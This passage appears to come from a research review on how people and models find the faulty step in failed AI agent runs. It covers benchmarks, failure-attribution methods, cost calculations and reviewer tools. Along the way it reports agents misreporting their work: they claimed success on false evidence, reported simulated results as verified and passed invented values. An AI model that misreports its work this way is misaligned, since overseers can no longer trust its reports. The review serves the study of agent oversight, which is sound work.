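*TreePlus*, which shows an item's neighbours as the branches of a tree, has the strongest evaluation of the designs in this section. Its makers compared it with an ordinary diagram of dots and lines in a study of 28 people. *Juniper*, by Nobre, Streit and Lex, reports that people did better with TreePlus on most tasks, including those about paths and connections. They were also more confident, and most of them preferred it.

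The result favours TreePlus as a whole, but it can't show how much users gained by starting from one item, because the two displays also differed in layout. A tree keeps its labels readable, while a diagram of a dense graph can become a tangle of lines. Separating these effects would have required a version of TreePlus that opened with the whole graph.

A tree also hides some links, because each item appears in only one place. TreePlus shows the missing links on request. An agent run shown as a tree would have the same problem if a step depended on several earlier ones. The misdirected message in the Alex Turner run depended on the original instruction and probably also on the renaming, but a tree would attach it to only one of them.

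Juniper, a tool by Nobre and colleagues, also builds a tree from a search result. It lists the items in rows so that a table beside the tree can show facts about each one. For an agent run, the rows could be steps, and the columns could show which file or account each step changed. About 50 to 60 rows fit on a large desktop screen, though Juniper can group items to save space.

Juniper can't show a large graph as a whole. Nobre and colleagues defend this by examining a published list of nine graph tasks. They count five as focus tasks, which require details of only a few items, such as finding an item's neighbours or following a path. They say two more, about the attributes of items and links, are mostly focus tasks too. The count covers types of task, so it doesn't show how often people do each one or which they do first. Nobre and colleagues also accept that an overview is useful in some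 situations.

Juniper's designers demonstrated it on a graph of characters from *Game of Thrones* and a graph of researchers and their papers, but didn't test it with users. They had considered measuring speed and accuracy but couldn't find a suitable tool to compare it with. Existing tools differ from Juniper in so many ways that a comparison would reveal little about any one feature. Building a fair alternative on the same software would have taken a lot of work, and the result of the comparison could have depended on how well they designed it.

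### Signposts to what is off the screen

May, Steiger and colleagues (2012), in *Using Signposts for Navigation in Large Graphs*, added the kind of road signs that van Ham and Perer had suggested to help users keep their bearings. Each signpost names a region outside the display and points to it from the visible item with the shortest route there. The software favours large regions when the user is far away and smaller ones as the user gets closer. It leaves out regions that are already partly visible.

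May and colleagues tested the signposts with 13 computing students on a graph of about 1,500 diseases and genes. The students had to find one item in each of two named categories and a path between them. Each student did one task with signposts and a similar one without. On average, they were faster with the signposts, changed focal items less often and opened fewer items to read about them. May and colleagues report no test of statistical significance, and with only 13 students, some of the difference may be due to chance.

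The task also suited the signposts unusually well because it named categories of disease from the same set that the signposts used as labels. Students could look for the words in the question and follow the arrows. A reviewer of an agent run would get this much help only if the run had labelled parts and one of the labels matched what the reviewer was looking for. May and colleagues say that the technique depends on meaningful labels, which people can't write by hand for a very large graph.

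Signposts didn't fully solve the problem of orientation either. When May and colleagues watched the students, they saw that people mainly struggled to remember where they had started and which parts they had already explored, and signs to other places don't help with this.

### Neighbours ranked by surprise

Van Ham and Perer's score favoured famous court cases. Facets, a tool by Pienta and colleagues, instead ranks an item's neighbours by how surprising they are and how well they fit the user's interests.

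Facets measures how surprising an item is by comparing its neighbours with the whole graph. For each feature, such as a film's year of release, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the feature's distribution among the neighbours and its distribution in the whole graph. To do this, the software averages the two distributions and measures how far each is from that average. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. Facets then takes a weighted sum of the divergences for all the features.

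In a graph where 10% of the films are old, a film scores about 0.15 for this feature if half of its neighbours are old, and about 0.76 if all of them are.

Facets measures interest by comparing an item's neighbours with the items the user has recently explored, and a lower divergence indicates more interest. At the start the user has no history, so Facets suggests surprising and important items.

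Pienta and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary user who has looked at several 1990s films and then picks *Blade Runner*. The most surprising neighbour is *The Creation of the Humanoids*, which ranks far below *Heat* and *Sin City* on a standard measure of importance. Well-connected films tend to have typical neighbours, so they are less likely to surprise.

A reviewer of an agent run might also benefit from seeing odd steps instead of well-connected ones. But an odd command surrounded by ordinary steps could score low, because the score depends on its neighbours. The measure of interest could also mislead the reviewer by suggesting more messages about waiting for Alex Turner after they had opened several.

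For each item, Facets summarises the features of its hidden neighbours in small charts, from which users can pick a neighbour. These charts give a local overview, and people in the user study spent much of their time with them.

That study had four participants, aged 21 to 27. After a ten-minute tutorial, they explored a graph of 17,074 films for half an hour. They began by browsing freely, then looked at the surprising neighbours of films they chose, and finally explored films from around the same year. *Facets* (Pienta, Kahng and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants found the tool easy to learn, easy to use and exciting. Two didn't fully understand at first how their own history affected the suggestions.

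The study didn't compare the tool with any other and set no tasks with right answers. Pienta and colleagues say that timing people would interfere with browsing out of curiosity. That is a fair reason when people are browsing films, but a reviewer of an agent run is looking for a bad step, and an experimenter can check whether the reviewer found it.

### Analysing before showing anything

Another way to delay the overview is to have software analyze the data first. In *Challenges in Visual Data Analysis*, Keim, Mansmann and colleagues (2006) rewrote the mantra for data too large to show in full: "Analyze first, show the important, zoom, filter and analyse further, details on demand". The opening screen still gives an overview, but only of what the software has selected as important.

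The rule works best when somebody already knows what is important. In the fluid project, the software found the fingers before the expert's two analyses, so in a sense it followed the rule. But it could do so only because the expert had spent weeks helping to define the fingers. For an unfamiliar kind of mistake in an agent run, a person may have to read runs before automating the search for it.

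Abello, Hadlak and colleagues (2013), in *A Modular Degree-of-Interest Specification for the Visual Analysis of Large Dynamic Networks*, warn that displays of graphs that change over time may merge or hide minor changes "to make room for a tidy overview". In their tool, users build a degree-of-interest score from separate parts, one of which can give higher scores to items that have just appeared or changed. The display tracks high-scoring items individually and the rest in aggregate. Users can also see which part of the score brought an item onto the screen, which van Ham and Perer's display didn't show.

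Abello and colleagues demonstrate their tool on a graph of 914,492 authors over 22 years. In an agent run, if the score included extra points for changes to user accounts, the renaming would appear on the first screen, however long the agent then waited. But someone would have to think of scoring account changes beforehand.

### The missing comparison

None of these projects directly tested overview-first against search-first. Luciani and colleagues write that a formal study of the different mantras would be interesting, but leave it out of their paper. They add that participants would need to be experts and that few are available.

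Instead of such a test, the designers mostly offer demonstrations and praise. The fluid expert helped define the fingers, tried out the designs, performed both analyses, gave feedback and surveyed the nine colleagues. Someone so closely involved can judge well whether a tool fits the work, but will find it hard to be impartial. The people who saw demonstrations may have been polite, and designers naturally choose examples in which their tool does well.

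The evaluations also measured little that would matter to an auditor. May and colleagues counted time and clicks, and the four users of Facets rated how much they liked it. The fluid researchers described what they had found, but nobody checked what they had missed.

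## What annotated agent runs show about the bad step

The makers of search-first designs rarely checked whether users found the right item. Researchers can check this for failed agent runs because people have marked the faulty step in several large collections of them. These collections also show how far into a run the faulty step tends to be and what kind of mistake it is. Both affect whether a summary or a search would lead a reviewer to it.

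### Three ways to read a log

Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, is still a standard test in late 2026. In each run, a team of agents tried to answer a question by searching the web, reading files or running code. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs have 5 to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a team that Microsoft engineers designed by hand.

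The three annotators also named the agent at fault and gave a reason for each label. They worked for 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, though the runs average only 22 steps.

Zhang and colleagues also had language models look for the faulty step in three ways, each of which resembles a way for a person to read:

- All at once: the model gets the whole log and names the step, like someone who reads everything before judging.
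- Step by step: the model gets one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake, like someone who reads from the top.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, gets that half, and repeats this until one step is left. This is like zooming in from an overview.

None of them resembles starting with a search. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. The table shows how often each method named exactly the right step, as a share of all 184 runs. The 2025 column averages the results when the methods were given the correct answer to the team's question and when they were not.

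| Method | GPT-4o (2025) | GLM-5.2 (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Qwen3.8-Max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10% | 18% | 15% | 16% |
| Step by step | 16% | 27% | 22% | 23% |
| Binary search | 16% | 32% | 35% | 38% |

In 2025, a model that read the whole log did worse at finding the bad step than picking one at random, which would have been right about 14% of the time. But the same method was the best at naming the agent at fault, with about 54% right. On the Magentic-One runs, it also came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step by step and 36% for binary search. Reading the whole log helped the model locate the error roughly, but reading closely was better for finding the exact step. On the longest runs, of 93 steps or more, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

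Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a combination close to "overview first, then details". The model read the whole log to name an agent, then went through that agent's steps one by one. This found the exact step in 12% of the Magentic-One runs, up from 8% for going step by step alone, but the model processed almost nine times as much text as it did when reading the log once.

Binary search moved ahead in the 2026 test, but its lead depends on the model. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, ran the same methods with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and got 7% for binary search and 29% for step by step. A ranking that changes from one model to another is poor evidence for how people should read.

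### The best methods of 2026

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, found the exact bad step in 49 to 53% of the Who&When runs, depending on the model. It divides a long run into segments and has a model summarize each one. The model then examines one segment in full alongside the summaries of the others, much like a person using overview+detail. DeFA also records which steps use the results of earlier ones, and follows these links to find a mistake's source and effects.

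In one run, for example, an agent retrieved a table of popular films at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared two rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team gave the wrong count. The model used the links between the three steps to identify step 16 as the bad step, which the annotators had also marked.

Luo and colleagues' method, CoLFA, is closer to search-first. It starts from the final result and works back through steps where one agent handed work to another or where an unusual name or number recurs. The model reads the selected steps in detail and a brief outline of the whole run. CoLFA found the exact step in 45 to 47% of the Who&When runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the strongest model in the test, did no better with it than a small model.

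Luo and colleagues also gave the same models the full text of every step, with the same instructions. Accuracy fell from 47% to 39% with one model and from 45% to 37% with the other. So the models did better when they had less to read and could see which parts belonged together. However, the test can't show how much the outline contributed, because the version without it also lacked the links between steps. CoLFA also can't find an error in a step it didn't select.

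The bad step is much harder to find in longer runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Their best method found the exact step in 24% of them and came within five steps in 37%. It uses summaries and an outline to choose suspicious steps, then reads the original text of those steps and of the instructions that led to them. CoLFA found the exact step in 22 to 24% of the same runs. Reading the whole log at once found it in 1 to 8%, depending on the study and the model.

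Some published accuracies are far higher, but they come from artificial errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 91% of 6,257 runs from a collection called Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast*, the collection's makers took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the labels very reliable, but it may also make the errors easier to spot. The *RecordRoute* program still found 87% of them with the content words hidden, which suggests that inserted errors have a recognisable style. On two collections of natural failures, the program found 27% and 37%.

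### Runs with no single bad step

Some of the models' wrong answers may really be disagreements about where the bad step is. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reread 29 of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them. They gave three reasons, and some runs had more than one:

- In nine runs, the team made several attempts at the task, and each attempt could have its own mistake.
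- In five runs, the blame was hard to divide between agents.
- In seven runs, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the step that the annotators had marked.

In one run, a team of agents made four attempts to find a web page. In the first, it scrolled through a list. In the second, it used a calendar, and the agent in charge told the browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made a mistake, but neither mistake explains why the scrolling had failed.

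The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. That definition settles such cases in principle, but nobody can tell from the log alone whether better scrolling would have worked. Ma and colleagues therefore change the suspected step and rerun the agents from there. This turned 18% of the failed Magentic-One runs into successes on one set of questions and 28% on another. Rerunning is the most direct test of a suspected step, but a rerun can also succeed by luck, and a reviewer can't safely rerun an agent that changes real accounts.

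The uncertain labels greatly affected measured accuracy. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators in 53% of the 15 clear runs and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that a method with 50% accuracy on Who&When may be closer to the limit of what the labels can measure than it seems.

The annotators of the longer runs also disagreed often. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had 22 computer science graduate students label runs, then compared 310 pairs of labels, each from two students who had labelled the same run. The students chose the same step in 40% of the pairs, and in 38% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed 60 runs with unclear or poorly supported labels.

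These students had AI-written summaries to help them navigate the runs, and had to support each label with evidence from the original record. Even with an overview and the full text, two careful readers usually chose different steps. Nobody labelled the same runs without summaries, so it is unclear whether the summaries helped.

Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude reread 88 of the Who&When runs and look for the earliest error that led to the failure. Claude chose the annotators' step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, the error was usually a wrong assumption in a plan, which the agents then acted on in the annotators' step. In most of the 11 runs where it chose a later step, the annotators' step was a real mistake that the agents had already repaired.

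Wang and colleagues also found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed other agents for 21 of the 25. A reviewer who looks only for an agent's bad decision could miss this kind of failure, although the error message is easy to find near the end of the log.

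### How early the error comes

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. The runs had a median length of 27 steps, and half of the decisive errors had happened by step 7. By step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when a command returned "not a git repository".

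A reviewer who searched for that message would land 21 steps after the mistake. A summary might make the error harder to find by including a statement that the agent entered the repository and built the site. To find the error, the reviewer would have to work backwards through the run, checking which folder the agent was in.

The agents in this study used 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may fail later or in other ways. But Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Who&When, where the error typically came 18% of the way through a run. By their measure, the failure became visible two-thirds of a run later. That gap is long almost by definition, because they counted a failure as visible only when the final output appeared or the run ended.

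In the longer runs of LongRCA Bench, the error usually came later. The median run had 145 steps, and the median distance from the error to the end was 48 steps. More than half of these runs are travel-planning tasks, in which agents first collect information and later combine it. At step 73 of one such run, an agent treated nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected the food budget but not the hotel cost.

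So a reviewer of coding runs has good reason to start at the beginning, while a reviewer of travel plans might do better to work back from the end. Working back can still take a long time, since 28% of the runs in LongRCA Bench have more than 100 steps after the error.

### What a summary would show and what a search could find

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the decisive errors by cause. In 58% of the runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored or misused it. The table lists the causes and leaves out the 0.6% of errors that fit no category. The last two columns are judgements based on the definitions, and nobody has tested them with reviewers.

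| Cause of the error | Share | Would a summary show it? | Could a query describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% | Often not, because it may repeat the assumption as a fact | Rarely, unless the reviewer already suspects the assumption |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% | Yes, to an expert who recognises a poor approach | Only if the reviewer knows what the agent should have used |
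| Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% | Yes, if the reviewer compares it with the task | Yes, using words from the requirement |
| Choosing a sound approach but carrying it out badly | 8.8% | It would show the approach but probably not the slip | Sometimes, through error messages |
| Meeting an obstacle outside the agent's control | 8.8% | Usually | Yes, through messages such as "connection refused" |
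| Misreading output | 4.4% | Not if it relies on the agent's reading | Rarely, because the words themselves look normal |
| Ignoring contrary evidence | 4.1% | Only if it includes the evidence | Often, through warnings and errors |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% | Yes, if it lists actions in order | As a pattern, such as an edit with no reading before it |

The shares depend on how researchers define the categories. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent tried to use the administrator command `sudo` and got the message "sudo: not found". It concluded that it lacked permission, but the message only meant that the program wasn't installed. Zhao and colleagues count this as an unchecked assumption, though it could also count as misread output. A search for "not found" would lead straight to the mistake in either category.

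*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used different categories to label the first failure the agent didn't recover from in each of 170 failed runs, which came from several kinds of work. The most common was misreading a tool's output (about 31%), followed by departing from instructions or the agreed plan (24%). Invented information accounted for 10%.

In their customer-service runs for an online shop, however, a third of the failures came from requests that lacked necessary information. A search can't find words the customer never wrote, and a summary would help only if its writer noticed what was missing.

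Invented information can be easier to search for. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents passed made-up values such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to their tools, and one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. A reviewer could search every run for words like "simulated" or "placeholder". Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error before the failure in 68 runs (72%), but the agents acted on it in only 7 of them. A reviewer could therefore often find such evidence, if they know what it contradicts.

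Finding misread output takes a different kind of search, because the reviewer has to compare two parts of the record. Barke and colleagues use software to make these comparisons. For example, when an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirts were available, the software counted the T-shirts in the shop's data and recorded that the number was wrong. A model given a list of such failed checks found the exact step in 43% of the shop runs, compared with 30% without the list.

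A failed check can also point to a symptom rather than the cause. In one run, the agent in charge treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not. The model instead identified the error as a content filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

Queries can describe patterns of behaviour as well as words. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that detect patterns such as repeated searching and skipped tests, and applied them to 2,500 coding runs. Repeated searching was the most reliable clue that a task was difficult. The rules work mainly as clues across many runs and could help a reviewer choose which runs to read, but Shu and colleagues don't claim that the rules identify the cause of failure in a single run.

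Reviewers need the task's requirements next to the record, however the record is displayed. Zhao and colleagues used a model to judge, from the beginnings of runs, whether each had already gone irreversibly wrong. Given only the name of the task, the model detected 3% of the failures caused by neglected requirements. Adding the main requirements raised this to 22%. For failures caused by unchecked assumptions, the detection rate rose from 15% to 32%. Obstacles in the environment were easier to detect from the agent's behaviour alone, and adding the requirements raised the rate only from 38% to 42%.

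Summaries that rely on the agent's closing message can also mislead reviewers. In 26% of the failed coding runs, the agent claimed success based on false evidence. This mostly began after the run could no longer be saved, so the end of the record was the least trustworthy part.

### What a wrong guess costs

A summary or a search can save work without being right every time. The calculation below illustrates how often it has to be right. It is this reference's own and doesn't come from a study.

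Suppose a failed run has 400 steps, divided into 20 segments of 20 steps. Reading a step takes 20 seconds, so a segment takes 400 seconds and the whole run takes 8,000. The run contains one error, which is equally likely to be at any step, and the reviewer recognises it when they read it.

A reviewer who reads the steps in order reaches the error at step 200.5 on average, halfway between step 1 and step 400. This takes 200.5 × 20 = 4,010 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

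**Reading summaries first.** Reading 20 summaries at 10 seconds each takes 200 seconds. The reviewer then reads the likeliest segment to its end, which takes another 400. Let s be the chance that the summaries point to the right segment. If they do, the search takes 600 seconds. If they don't, the reviewer reads the other 19 segments in random order. The right one is equally likely to come at any point, so on average they read ten of them, which adds 4,000 seconds and makes 4,600. The average is:

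600s + 4,600(1 − s) = 4,600 − 4,000s

This equals 4,010 seconds when s = 590 ÷ 4,000, or about 0.15. (The formula assumes that the reviewer finishes the segment even after seeing the error, to understand what happened around it. Stopping at the error would save 190 seconds and lower the break-even point to 0.10.)

**Searching first.** A search returns ten hits. Checking one takes 100 seconds, enough to read the matching step and four steps around it. Let r be the chance that the error is among the steps the reviewer checks. If it is, the reviewer gets to it after 5.5 hits on average, or 550 seconds. If it isn't, they spend 1,000 seconds on the hits and then read the run in order, which makes 5,010. The average is:

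550r + 5,010(1 − r) = 5,010 − 4,460r

This equals 4,010 seconds when r = 1,000 ÷ 4,460, or about 0.22.

| Chance of pointing to the right place | Summaries first | Search first | Reading in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,400 s | 4,787 s | 4,010 s |
| 25% | 3,600 s | 3,895 s | 4,010 s |
| 50% | 2,600 s | 2,780 s | 4,010 s |
| 75% | 1,600 s | 1,665 s | 4,010 s |
| 100% | 600 s | 550 s | 4,010 s |

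The break-even points are low because a wrong guess wastes much less time than a right one saves. A bad summary wastes about 10 minutes and a bad search about 17, while a good one of either kind can save almost an hour. A useless one would still do harm, since a reviewer who picked a segment at random would be right 5% of the time and lose six and a half minutes on average.

If summaries and a search are equally likely to be right, summaries are slightly faster until that chance reaches about 89%. But the chances will rarely be equal. A reviewer investigating a complaint about a renamed account could search for the command that renames accounts, so r might be close to 1. Someone who knows only that the run failed has nothing so specific to search for, and their r could easily be below 0.22.

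Nobody has measured s or r for human reviewers, but the automatic methods give a rough idea. The best method on LongRCA Bench came within five steps of the error in 37% of runs, well above the break-even point for summaries. Those runs were shorter than 400 steps, though, and the method did much more than read summaries.

The evidence on searching is weaker. Duan and colleagues ranked the steps of 126 short Who&When runs by how well their words matched the task description. The error was among the top three steps in 66% of the runs, compared with 35% for a random ranking. It ranked first in 13%, hardly more than the 12% for a random choice. On a second collection of natural failures, the top-ranked step was the error 8% of the time, slightly less often than a random choice. These searches used the words of the task because an automated search has no complaint or suspicion to start from.

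### When the assumptions fail

The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer recognises the error on sight. Two students who read the same long run usually marked different steps. In 71% of the successful coding runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, so someone who reads from the top and stops at the first mistake may stop too early, at a harmless one. A reviewer who reaches the decisive error but doesn't recognise it will take longer than any of the three formulas predicts.

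The error is also more likely to be in some parts of a run than in others. In the coding runs, the average decisive error came at about step 12 and the average run had 42 steps, so the error came roughly 28% of the way through. If it came that early in a 400-step run, reading in order would take only about 2,270 seconds. Searching first would have to succeed about 37% of the time to be worthwhile. Summaries would have to be right about 26% of the time, if the reviewer went back to reading in order after a wrong guess. For travel plans, where the error tends to come late, the break-even points would be lower than in the original calculation.

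Reading a step probably takes longer than 20 seconds. Barke and colleagues' annotators took an average of 24 minutes for Magentic-One runs with a median of 33 steps, or very roughly 44 seconds per step. If reading a step took 40 seconds and a summary still took 10, the break-even point for summaries would fall slightly, to 0.12. The break-even point for searching would stay the same if checking a hit also took twice as long.

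The calculation also leaves out the time a reviewer may need to look up what happened earlier when they read a segment from the middle of a run. These lookups would make both shortcuts slower, but links to the relevant earlier steps could reduce the delay.

### Clearing a run that has no error

If nothing went wrong in a run, an auditor who wants to be sure of that has to read it all, which takes 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. Reading the summaries first raises the total to 8,200 seconds, and starting with ten search hits raises it to 9,000. Neither shortcut can save time, because a summary may have left out a bad step and a search may have used the wrong words.

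Stopping early is possible, but then some risk remains. In the 1,300 runs that Desai and colleagues audited, 13.8% contained at least one suspicious action. Suppose an auditor's search would catch half of such actions and it finds nothing. The chance that the run still contains one is:

(0.138 × 0.5) ÷ (0.138 × 0.5 + 0.862) = 0.074

The search has reduced the risk from about 14% to 7%. If it caught 90% of such actions, the remaining risk would be under 2%. But an auditor can calculate the remaining risk only if they know what share of these actions the search misses, and somebody has to read a sample of runs in full to find that out.

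A search can show that a run contains no actions of one well-defined kind. If the log records every command and only three commands can change an account, a search for all three can show that the agent changed none. A search can't rule out a kind of error that the auditor didn't think of, but reading every step can, if the auditor recognises the error on sight. An auditor who overlooks one bad step in five would still have about a 3% risk of having missed one after reading all 400 steps.

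## Tools and user studies for people who read agent runs

Some current tools for reading agent runs first show a summary or graph of the run, some show its steps in order, and others start with a question from the reviewer. Their makers have begun to test them in user studies, though mostly by comparing them with plain logs.

### What the reviewer sees first

Most of the newer tools open with a graph. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a viewer for coding agents that splits the work on each request into one card per subtask. Each card contains a diagram with an icon for each action, and failed actions are red. The reviewer picks a card, then clicks an icon to reach the matching part of the record.

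*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) merges repeated actions into a single node, so an agent that repeats itself produces a visible loop. The runs in the paper average 35,664 lines, and their graphs average about 35 nodes. The reviewer chooses a run from a searchable list and clicks a node to read the agent's reasoning, action and result.

TraceView applies most of the mantra to agents that repair programs. Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe reviewers moving between overview, filtering and details on demand. The first graph has one node per step. Reviewers can filter it by the type of link between steps, such as "repetition" or "misinterpretation", and click on a node for the full text. But somebody has to label those links first, and in an earlier project by other researchers, the first round of labelling for 120 runs took months.

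Two tools are for longer and more varied work. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a research agent's run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Some branches are directions the agent considered and then dropped or postponed. Clicking on a node opens a card about that turn, and a "walk" mode goes through the turns in order. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, produces a report with a timeline on which language models have labelled what the agent was doing. Each label links to the turns it describes.

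Other tools show the steps in order. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) looks like a chat program with two columns, one for the agent's exchanges with the language model and one for its exchanges with its tools. A language model summarizes each message in one sentence, which the reviewer can click to read the original. A side panel lists every change to the code. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) opens with a cartoon office in which each agent has a desk. The reviewer can select a desk to see a feed of that agent's steps, a timeline of its work or a detailed log.

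Three tools from 2025 have a narrower purpose. AGDebugger lets developers inspect the messages a team of agents exchanged, edit one and restart the team from that point. Jyu and colleagues say SeaView mainly presents single runs as formatted text, while Sajadi and colleagues emphasise its comparisons between runs. IBM's Agent Trajectory Explorer displays runs and collects people's feedback on them.

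Users of Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, start by describing a kind of behaviour in plain language, and a language model then flags the runs that appear to show it. None of the other tools here starts this way, though several have a search or filter function. In October 2026, Pilditch and colleagues described Docent as a prominent tool for exploring patterns of behaviour across many runs using language models.

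The categories overlap. AgentStepper's column of one-sentence summaries shows the run in order, but it also condenses the whole run, so it counts as an overview too.

### Understanding a run and finding a bug

Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper on 12 computer science students, half of them doctoral candidates. Six used AgentStepper and six read the raw logs in the code editor VS Code. Everyone did the same three tasks, each using a finished run from a different coding agent.

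The first task was to understand a run in which an agent added income tracking to a personal finance program, then got stuck repeating one edit. People had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions, some about the whole run and some about details such as which packages the agent had installed. Typical scores were almost the same, at 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the logs.

In the other two tasks, people had 12 minutes to find the bug that had made the agent fail. One agent's software never applied its edits to the code. The other's couldn't connect to the isolated environment where it was supposed to run tests. Each time, three of five people found the bug with AgentStepper and one of six with the logs. (Hutter and Pradel left out one person who already knew both agents.)

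They report both differences as statistically significant, but the groups are too small to support that. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each task. The combined result, 6 of 10 against 2 of 12, looks more convincing, but the same people did both tasks, so it is weaker evidence than 22 separate attempts would be.

AgentStepper's advantage, if it is real, probably came from its list of code changes. In the first bug task, the log looked normal because the agent's tool returned a success message for the edit, but AgentStepper showed that the code hadn't changed. This may also explain why AgentStepper helped so little with the comprehension questions, since people could answer many of them by finding the right passage in the log.

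The experiment compares all of AgentStepper's features at once with raw text. It probably doesn't test one of the main features, pausing a live agent and going through its actions one at a time, because the runs had already ended. It also doesn't isolate the effect of search, because people with the logs could start by searching them in VS Code, and the results don't separate those who searched from those who scrolled. Both bugs were in the software around the language model, and a bad decision by the model might be harder to recognise.

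### Graphs and feeds compared with plainer viewers

Three other teams measured accuracy and time.

| Tool | People | Compared with | Correct answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 20 | The terminal display of a coding agent | 95% v 76% | 44 s v 100 s per question |
| AgentGUI | 8 | The agent's own dashboard | 93% v 80% | 90 s v 145 s per question |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 | A command-line viewer | 84% v 8% | 3 people v none finished in 10 minutes |

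To test VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues took excerpts from ten real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, on what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each participant answered five questions with VibeTrace's diagram and five with the terminal text. The results are good evidence that a diagram with failures in red is easier to interpret than terminal output. But each excerpt covered only part of a session, so participants didn't have to find the right part of a long run.

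In the AgentGUI quiz, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues removed that difficulty in another way. They told people where in the interface to find the relevant information, so that unfamiliarity with a tool wouldn't affect the results. The study therefore measures how quickly people can look something up once they know where it is. The largest time savings were on questions about the files an agent had produced (74 seconds) and how it had spent its time (59 seconds).

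Participants in the Graphectory Viewer study had to find a run, out of 25, with an unusual feature, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a tool result longer than 20,000 characters. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice may have helped them with the graphs. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the tasks may favour visual search. Four of the five tasks set exact conditions on counts or lengths, which a short script could have checked without either viewer.

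Sajadi and colleagues collected only ratings, from five researchers. Participants gave moving between overview and detail a median usefulness rating of 5 out of 5. Ratings for whether people could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. Participants wanted short summaries on the nodes instead of labels such as "T0" and "A0". Uninformative labels were also a problem in Pirolli's fisheye tree.

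### Checklists that made people more confident

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied a different task, deciding whether an agent's final answer was right. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web. Its display lists the agent's actions in order, with summaries in between and screenshots at the side.

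One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This was the most common mistake, and only three people noticed it.

The second study tried three kinds of summary, each with the full record still available. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text whose statements linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. But showing the process may also have a weakness, since when people accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

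The third study comes closest to isolating the effect of adding a summary to a record. Each participant judged some answers with the ordinary record and others with the same record plus a checklist linked to it. The checklist version also had highlighted passages and links to the websites. Participants were right 77% of the time with the checklist and 73% without it, a negligible difference. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 without. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without.

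The confidence result is uncertain with so few participants, but it is worrying because the checklists repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. The study can't show what would happen if someone had checked the checklist against the evidence.

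### How people actually read runs

Suh and colleagues asked their 14 participants, all researchers who use agents, how they normally review an agent's output. Thirteen said they skimmed and focused on whatever looked important. Twelve asked the agent follow-up questions. Only two read everything from beginning to end.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. It also cites a study of four software engineers who paid less attention as a task went on.

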